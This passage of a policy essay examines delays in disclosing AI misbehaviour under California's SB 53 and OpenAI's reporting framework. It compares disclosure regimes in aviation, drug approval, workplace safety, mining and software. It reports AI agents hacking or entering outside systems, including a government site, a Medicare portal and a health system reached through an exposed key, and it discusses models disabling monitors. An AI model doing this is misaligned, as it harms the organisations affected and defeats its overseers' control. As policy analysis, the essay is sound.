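Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, like OpenAI, disclosed similar incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. It is unclear whether any of the three told a government earlier, so the delay could mean that a company found the incident late, reported it promptly to officials who kept it confidential, or knew about it and told nobody.

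OpenAI's agents hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring of 2026, and company officials knew but chose not to disclose it, according to Reuters reporting in The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI later said the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It acknowledged an intrusion at RubyGems only after outsiders had made it public.

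Outsiders can shorten the first delay too. Transluce, an independent AI research lab, found traces of agents' activity in data on the open web and showed them to OpenAI. On 25 September, Transluce announced that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried a rudimentary hack on a website of the US Department of Education's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department said it had found no effect on its website or databases.

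Transluce also found activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce Departments and at state websites in California, Maryland, Illinois, Texas and New York. It could not clearly attribute all of this activity to OpenAI, according to WVIA's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure*. OpenAI disclosed the same day that its models had used two Securities and Exchange Commission websites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. It said the models had reached only public information on the SEC sites.

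We have these findings because one lab, Transluce, happened to look and the agents had left evidence in public. If an agent disables a monitor inside its developer's own network, outsiders have no evidence to find, and the length of the first delay depends on the developer alone.

### OpenAI's targets for publication

On 16 September, OpenAI set itself deadlines for reporting misbehaviour by its models. SB 53 barely limits how long it can wait to do so. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* contains the deadlines and six reports of misbehaviour. The company admitted that it had often waited until it could combine several incidents in one report, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The oldest of the six cases dated from October 2025, about 11 months earlier.

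Any employee can now flag an incident, and the safety and alignment teams decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

| Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Needs a minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Needs a larger investigation | No fixed timetable |

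Twelve business days is usually a little over two weeks, so OpenAI aims to publish some incidents about as fast as California requires developers to report them privately. But its third track, for complex cases, has no publication deadline. This track particularly covers incidents that affect other organisations, which are the ones outsiders most need to hear about. OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach would have belonged there, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

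The Medicare breach would presumably have taken the slow track as well. OpenAI left it out of the six reports, although it had emailed Services Australia six days earlier. Holding back was reasonable at that point because the agency had only just confirmed the vulnerability and publication might have attracted attackers. That reason no longer applies once the agency has secured the server, so it doesn't justify an open-ended delay.

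The targets are also voluntary, so OpenAI can miss one without breaking a law, and its own staff choose the track. The Indian Express reports that the company was working on proposals for disclosing safety and security incidents to the US government.

### Early and uncertain, or late and complete?

Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting the agencies, and had since learned that it is better to inform them "even with partial information". OpenAI's report was still incomplete when it emailed them 29 days after the internal record. In the email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. By late September, according to Anews, it said the model had accessed internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI may have meant different things by "credentials" in the two statements, but Services Australia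 would reasonably have taken the first as reassurance.

Officials made a similar mistake. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, initially said that agents' contact with three other Australian websites appeared to be "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI later admitted that its models had found an exposed access key for a Victorian health reporting system and used it to retrieve configuration details and survey statistics.

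Developers still have reason to do some checking before they report. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations, and it says most of the activity it has reviewed was routine research on public web pages. If it had sent an urgent warning about every unusual page visit, the agencies might have stopped reading its warnings. A first explanation can also mislead officials, as OpenAI's early account of the Hugging Face breach may have done.

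A rough calculation suggests that early reports are worth many false alarms. If an official needs half a day to assess a preliminary notice and one notice in 20 matters, the agency spends ten working days on each useful warning. That seems a reasonable use of time if the warning arrives 29 days sooner and lets the agency fix a vulnerability in a government server. If only one notice in 1,000 matters, each useful warning takes 500 working days, and the agency would need a stricter threshold or a faster way to sort the notices.

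Developers can report both quickly and completely if the rules require different information at different times. A first notice could give the date of the event, the systems affected, whether the activity has stopped, and whether the company is still using the model. Later reports would correct any errors and explain the cause.

In rough outline, Europe's code requires a first report by a set deadline and a final report after the incident is resolved. If its five-day deadline had applied to the Medicare breach from 12 August, OpenAI would have owed a first report by 17 August and, if the incident was still unresolved, an update by 14 September. Kodama and Chen mention no limit on how long resolution may take, but the developer must send updates until then.

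SB 53 makes follow-up reports optional. A developer that learns more after its first report "may file an amended report". If a developer reported to the Office that an agent had reached one outside server, then discovered that it had reached 40 more, it might not have to correct the report. The rule against false statements might not apply either, because the first report was true as far as the developer knew. Legislators could fix this by changing "may" to "must" for any new fact that makes the incident materially more serious.

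Updates also need to arrive soon enough to inform decisions about releases. An uncertain first report justifies a short restriction better than a long one, because officials can lift the restriction if the danger turns out to be minor. Weekly updates would have given officials new information during the limited launch of GPT-5.6, but they might have received none under Europe's minimum of one update every four weeks.

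## Evidence from aviation, medicines, workplace safety and software

The effect of confidentiality can't be separated from other causes in the AI cases of 2026. But other industries have used private reports, publicity and publication deadlines for decades. Researchers have measured parts of the problem there, such as how much companies leave out when they describe a regulator's private objections.

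Four questions help to judge whether a result from another industry applies to AI:

- Can the company repair the danger after release? If not, publicity after the launch comes too late.
- Can outsiders detect the danger? If they can, the company gains less by hiding it.
- Would publication help attackers? If so, there is a reason for secrecy that has nothing to do with candour.
- Can the regulator stop the product? If it can, public pressure matters less.

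### Confidential reports from airline crews

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a confidential reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. NASA's analysts can call the reporter with questions. They then remove the names, return the part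 of the form that identifies the reporter, and put many of the accounts in a public database.

NASA keeps the reporter's identity secret but publishes much of what the reporter said. By contrast, California officials know which company wrote each internal-use summary, and the public can't read any of the summaries.

The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except reports of accidents and crimes, which the scheme excludes. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it will waive the fine or suspension if the person reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, people who lacked the necessary qualifications or competence, or anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. This is close to the narrow safe harbour that Kaplow and Shavell's model supports, since a pilot can't use a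 report to excuse a deliberate act.

NASA has received well over a million reports, so aviation workers clearly use the system. But the number of reports doesn't show how common a problem is. If reports of pilots lining up with the wrong runway double, pilots may be making the mistake more often, or they may only be more willing to report it. Crews also have most reason to file when they think the FAA might have noticed their mistake, so the reports probably overrepresent visible errors.

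The volume of reports doesn't show that the system prevents accidents either. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but engines, training and collision warnings improved too, and there is no similar country without a reporting system to compare. The closest thing to an experiment is the change from the FAA to NASA, which suggests that people admit mistakes more readily to a body that can't punish them. This evidence is weak because the FAA had run its own scheme for only about a year.

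An AI developer's position differs from a pilot's. A pilot who reports a mistake has no product to sell, might die in the next accident, and often loses nothing from the remedy, such as a clearer chart. A developer that reports a dangerous model may lose a launch. NASA can also hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, whereas Kolt and colleagues conceded that readers might identify an AI developer from its tests. The aviation system is a better model for a channel through which individual AI engineers could report errors and near misses, including their own, than for reporting by developers.

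### When an airline reported itself

Airlines can use a separate FAA programme to report their own violations. The FAA normally doesn't fine an airline that reports promptly, stops the violation at once and fixes the cause.

In March 2007, Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed compulsory inspections for fuselage cracks on 46 aircraft. The FAA later said that Southwest had flown them on almost 60,000 flights since the inspections were due. Southwest then flew them on another 1,451 flights in the eight days after it discovered the problem. Six of the aircraft had cracks. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that an FAA supervisor had let the flights continue. Two FAA inspectors raised the alarm and later testified to Congress. In 2008, the FAA proposed fining Southwest $10.2 million.

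This is one case, and it became famous because the programme failed. Still, it closely resembles the confidential version of the worked example, since in both the company told its regulator about a danger and kept using the product. The FAA had the power to ground the aircraft but lacked an official willing to use it. The FAA acted publicly only after its own employees had complained, which supports the argument for auditing regulators as well as companies.

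### What drug companies leave out

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides not to approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter explaining why. For years the FDA treated these letters as confidential, and companies could choose how much to tell the public.

Peter Lurie and colleagues worked at the FDA and could read the letters. In a 2015 article in the BMJ, a medical journal, they compared the letters with the companies' press releases. According to *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* (Karst and Torrente, 2015), Lurie's team examined 61 letters from August 2008 to June 2013, 48 about conventional drugs and 13 about biological products. They split each letter into separate objections and looked for each one in the press release.

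In their press releases, companies mentioned 93 of the 687 objections in the FDA's complete response letters, or 14%. The rate was about as low for the important objections, with companies mentioning 30 of 191 about whether the drug worked and 22 of 150 about safety, according to RAPS's *FDA researchers make case for more transparency*. For 18% of the letters, companies issued no press release, and for about another 21%, the press release matched nothing in the letter, according to BioCentury's *FDA study shows few public disclosures from complete response letters* (2015). The public therefore learned none of the FDA's reasons in more than a third of cases. Doshi (2015) noted in *The many problems of the research enterprise* that no company had published the letter itself.

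Lurie and colleagues also found that seven FDA letters mentioned higher death rates among patients who had taken the drug, but only one of the matching press releases did. Companies more often disclosed FDA requests for new trials of safety or effectiveness, which are expensive. These requests appeared in 19 of the 32 matching press releases, perhaps because investors would soon notice the delay.

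Companies disclose even less at an earlier stage, when the FDA can refuse to start reviewing an application it considers inadequate. The agency explains its reasons in a refuse-to-file letter. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) found that applicants had announced only 16 of 103 such letters and 35 (5%) of the 644 reasons in them. Of all the reasons, 84% concerned scientific deficiencies rather than paperwork.

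The difference between the two kinds of letter fits the theory that staying silent hurts a company more when outsiders know a result exists. Investors usually know roughly when the FDA will decide on a drug, and they will ask questions if the date passes without news. They pay less attention to whether the FDA has agreed to start a review. AI developers' internal tests are more like this earlier stage, because few outsiders know when the tests take place.

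These studies measure what companies say, not what they do about the problem. Counting objections also gives a labelling problem the same weight as a safety problem, so a company could leave out most objections and still give a fair summary, though that doesn't excuse leaving out the deaths. The studies are strong evidence that companies' voluntary announcements don't make a regulator's private knowledge public, and there is no obvious reason why AI developers would be more forthcoming about a regulator's objections.

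The FDA's rejection letters are weaker evidence that secrecy leads to dangerous launches, because a company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, whatever the public knows. Secrecy matters more when the letter concerns a new use for a drug already on the market, because doctors can prescribe the drug for that use anyway. Barbara Mintzes, a pharmacy professor, told Reuters Health that publishing these letters would be particularly useful to patients, according to The Rheumatologist. An AI regulator would have a similar problem if it objected privately to a new feature of a model that millions of people were already using.

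### Publishing the letters

The European Medicines Agency must publish its reasons for refusing a drug, according to Clinical Research News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015). Companies still apply to it because they can't sell to European patients without approval. Publicity is therefore unlikely to drive companies away from a regulator whose permission they need, but it might well deter them from joining a voluntary scheme such as the American framework for testing AI models.

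The FDA has since become more open too. In July 2025 it published more than 200 complete response letters for drugs it had later approved. In September it released 89 more for pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new letters soon after sending them. It removes trade secrets and other confidential commercial information before publishing the letters.

The release of the first batch of letters was similar to staged disclosure. The companies had already solved the problems well enough to win approval, so publication probably did little harm to their sales, but it also put little pressure on them. The prompt release of new letters is a better test. Researchers can now compare press releases from before and after September 2025 to see whether companies admit more when reporters can check their statements against the letters. They could also check whether companies fix problems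 sooner, which Lurie and colleagues couldn't measure in their study.

### Press releases about workplace violations

The best evidence on publicity comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces. In May 2009, OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a penalty above $40,000 in most regions or $45,000 in the others. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications.

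In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used this cutoff to estimate how a press release affects other employers. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably about as dangerous as one with a $39,000 penalty, but OSHA was much more likely to publicise the larger penalty. Johnson compared later inspections of workplaces that were near those just above or just below the cutoff and in the same sector. Employers couldn't easily aim for a penalty just below the cutoff because OSHA had told only its own staff about it.

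OSHA didn't follow the rule perfectly, so Johnson needed two steps. Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by 24 percentage points, and inspectors later found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection at workplaces within 5 kilometres. If the press releases caused the whole difference, each one reduced violations at nearby workplaces by

0.40 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 1.7,

compared with an average of 2.3. That is a fall of 73%. The table shows results from the online appendix to Johnson's article.

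| Other workplaces in the same sector | Fall in violations per inspection | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 km | 1.68 | 0.64 |
| Within 10 km | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Within 25 km | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| Within 50 km | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Within 10 km, where unions are stronger | 1.77 | 0.65 |
| Within 10 km, where unions are weaker | 0.00 | 0.52 |

The 73% estimate is imprecise. With a standard error of 0.64, the true fall within 5 kilometres could plausibly be as small as 0.4 violations, or about a fifth. But the evidence that violations fell is convincing. In *Regulation by Shaming*, an earlier working paper version of the study, Johnson (2017) found no effect when he repeated the analysis with made-up cutoffs, and none in workplaces from other sectors. Serious accidents also fell, so employers weren't just preparing for inspections.

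Johnson's most widely quoted result is that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to match the effect of one press release. He did not observe this but calculated it from earlier research on how much an inspection improves safety. The 2017 version gave a figure of at least 40, calculated by multiplying about 20 inspections in each neighbourhood by an effect roughly twice that of inspecting a workplace directly. That calculation left out workplaces more than 5 kilometres away. The estimate depends heavily on such choices.

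Johnson's evidence is less clear about the company named in the press release. Later inspections of the same workplace found 1.4 fewer violations if its penalty had been above the cutoff. But the difference was about half as large, and not statistically significant, when he left out inspections prompted by complaints, referrals or accidents. The main benefit seems to come from other employers trying to avoid similar publicity.

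### Who responds to the publicity?

Employers improved only where unions were relatively strong. Johnson thinks this is because workers there could use the bad news to demand safer conditions. Customers may matter too. Starbucks dropped a flavouring supplier a week after OSHA publicised the supplier's violations, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. The school also reports that company lawyers told a former head of OSHA that their clients feared the agency's press releases more than its fines.

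This both strengthens and weakens the case for publicizing AI risks. AI researchers are scarce and can easily find another job, so they may have even more bargaining power than union members. But factory workers demand safety because they get hurt themselves. Most people a dangerous AI model might hurt don't work for the developer or buy from it, so they have much less leverage.

Publicity can also bring a regulator more information. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) found that whistleblower tips rose by about 15% at nearby workplaces in the same industry after an OSHA press release. The rise was larger when the release mentioned OSHA's whistleblowing programme, and in counties where employees had stronger legal protection. The extra tips led to more inspections, more detected violations and fewer injuries.

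That result complicates the argument that publicity reduces the information regulators get, because employees may tell officials more even if companies tell them less. It is consistent with Johnson's finding of fewer violations, because he counted violations per inspection, and the total found can still rise with more inspections. The effect would probably be smaller for AI as long as SB 53 protects only a small group of employees, some of whom might not know that they can report to the state.

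OSHA's inspectors had already found the violations in all of these cases. The studies therefore compare public findings with less public ones, and can't show whether employers would have reported violations that inspectors hadn't found. For the worked example, Johnson's results suggest that publicity can harm a company enough to change its behaviour, but they don't show how many companies would hide a flaw to avoid it.

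### Mine safety in financial reports

An explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia in April 2010. Congress responded with a section in that year's Dodd-Frank Act, which mostly concerns banks. The section requires mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety violations in their regular financial reports. American companies must also file a special notice within four business days of receiving an imminent danger order from an inspector.

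All of this information was already public. The mine safety regulator had published its inspection results online since 2000, usually within a day. But the site had few visitors, and outsiders had to do some work to total the violations across one company's mines.

In *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016) compared mines belonging to 151 registered companies with mines whose owners didn't have to file these reports. After the law took effect, citations per hour of inspection fell by 11% and injuries by 13% at the registered companies' mines, relative to the other mines. Output per hour of labour also fell, which cost coal mines about 0.9% of their revenue.

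Some of the pressure may have come from investors. Share prices fell by an average of 0.41% when a company filed notice of an imminent-danger order, and mutual funds reduced their holdings, especially funds that advertised socially responsible investing. The reaction was weaker when the order appeared only on the regulator's website.

The main weakness of this evidence is that Congress acted because of a disaster, and public anger might have frightened large, well-known companies more than small private ones even without the new reports. Christensen and colleagues checked this by looking at an earlier mine safety law, from 2006, that also followed fatal accidents but applied to every mine. The two groups responded similarly to that law, so this explanation is less likely but still possible.

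The study suggests that it matters where a company publishes bad news. A developer can satisfy SB 53 by putting a summary in a long technical document on its own website, which few customers or investors will read. The same summary in a financial report or a purchasing contract might have more influence. Share prices can affect managers at Google or Meta directly, but a privately held developer would feel this pressure mostly when raising money.

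Like the OSHA research, the mining study compares more publicity with less, and regulators inspected every mine whatever its owner disclosed. The 13% fall in injuries is not a good estimate of what would happen if California published its confidential AI summaries. The effect could be larger, because the public would learn something new, or smaller, because developers write the summaries themselves and might make them vaguer.

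### Does publication speed up software repairs?

Software is the only one of these industries where researchers have directly compared private and public disclosure of similar dangers. The best-known study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora et al., 2010), used records from CERT, an American centre that receives reports of software flaws and privately warns the companies responsible. At that time, CERT usually published the flaws after 45 days. The study estimated that publication made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix on any given day. Companies also fixed severe flaws faster than minor ones.

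The comparison is difficult because researchers don't choose at random which flaws to keep private. If they report the most dangerous flaws privately, and companies repair those first anyway, private reporting will look more effective than it is.

*Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, reanalyzes data that Arora and colleagues had released on software flaws from 2001 to 2003. In the raw data, flaws that had been public from the start went unrepaired for longer than private ones. But after adjusting for severity, year and type of company, the blogger concluded that private flaws took 35% longer to repair, or 63% longer in a revised model.

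That conclusion seems to misread the model, which estimates the chance of a repair on a given day, so a positive coefficient for private disclosure means a faster repair. The blog's own results for severe flaws and open-source software follow this pattern. Read this way, the coefficients imply that, for a flaw of average severity, a private report made a repair on any given day about 2.8 times as likely in 2001, 1.4 times as likely in 2002, and 0.7 times as likely in 2003, the only year in which publication helped. The blogger also calls the model's fit very poor.

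Arora and colleagues' study deserves more weight because it is more careful and its results were similar in a second dataset. But the size of the effect is uncertain, and the data are more than 20 years old. Companies have since set up security teams and got used to publication deadlines.

The study may also understate the difference between a deadline and permanent secrecy. A company that received a private warning from CERT already had a reason to hurry because it knew that publication was coming in a few weeks, whereas a developer that sends a confidential summary to California faces no publication date.

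Releasing a repair sooner doesn't protect people who don't install it. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes an analysis of 15 months of attacks. For about nine months, attackers exploited flaws faster than defenders repaired them. Either side could gain the advantage depending on when attack code was released. This is a serious objection to publishing working attacks, but not to announcing that a flaw exists.

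### Applying the four questions to AI

The table compares these industries with three kinds of AI danger.

| Danger | Can the company repair it after release? | Can outsiders detect it? | Does publication help attackers? | Can the regulator stop the product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by airline crews | Often, by changing procedures or training | Often | Rarely | Yes |
| A new drug that harms patients | It can recall the drug, but not undo the harm | Rarely before approval | No | Yes |
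| Hazards in workplaces and mines | Usually | Workers and inspectors can | No | In mines, yes; elsewhere OSHA usually needs a court order |
| Software flaws | Usually, if users install the repair | Often | Yes, until users install the repair | Rarely |
| A weak safeguard on an AI model that runs on the developer's servers | Yes | Often | Yes, until the repair | In the EU, yes; in California, no |
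| Dangerous abilities in a model with published weights | No | Yes, after release | Yes | Only effectively before release |
| An internal model that evades monitoring | Yes, or the developer can stop using it | Almost never | Only if the report describes the monitoring in detail | SB 53 gives California no such power, and the EU's powers mainly concern the market |

The software evidence applies best to weak safeguards on a model that the developer runs itself. Someone outside the company might find the same weakness, and users don't have to install the fix. A short period of secrecy followed by publication therefore makes even more sense here than in ordinary software. But retraining a model may take longer than correcting a line of code and can create new weaknesses, so a 90-day limit borrowed from software might sometimes be too short.

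Models with published weights are more like drugs, because a later warning can't undo the harm. The FDA's experience suggests that a regulator can keep its objections private and still prevent a dangerous launch if the company needs its permission. That experience is much weaker support for confidential reporting in California, where officials can't stop a release. The comparison also makes AI regulators look more capable than they are, because the FDA receives detailed trial data and has decades of experience judging it.

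Internal models are the hardest case. The OSHA and mining studies suggest that publicity could make developers more careful, since a repair is possible and a general description wouldn't help attackers much. But workplace and mine inspectors find violations themselves, whereas officials would depend on an AI developer to tell them that its model had disabled a monitor. The studies therefore can't show how many developers would keep quiet if they expected publication.

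There are also far fewer AI developers than mines or factories. Johnson could compare almost 10,000 inspections within 5 kilometres of penalised workplaces, and Christensen and colleagues could count injuries at many mines every year. Catastrophic AI incidents are too rare for such comparisons. Even if publication made developers twice as careful, a similar study of AI might not detect the change for many years, unless regulators collected consistent records of less serious events such as escapes from tests.
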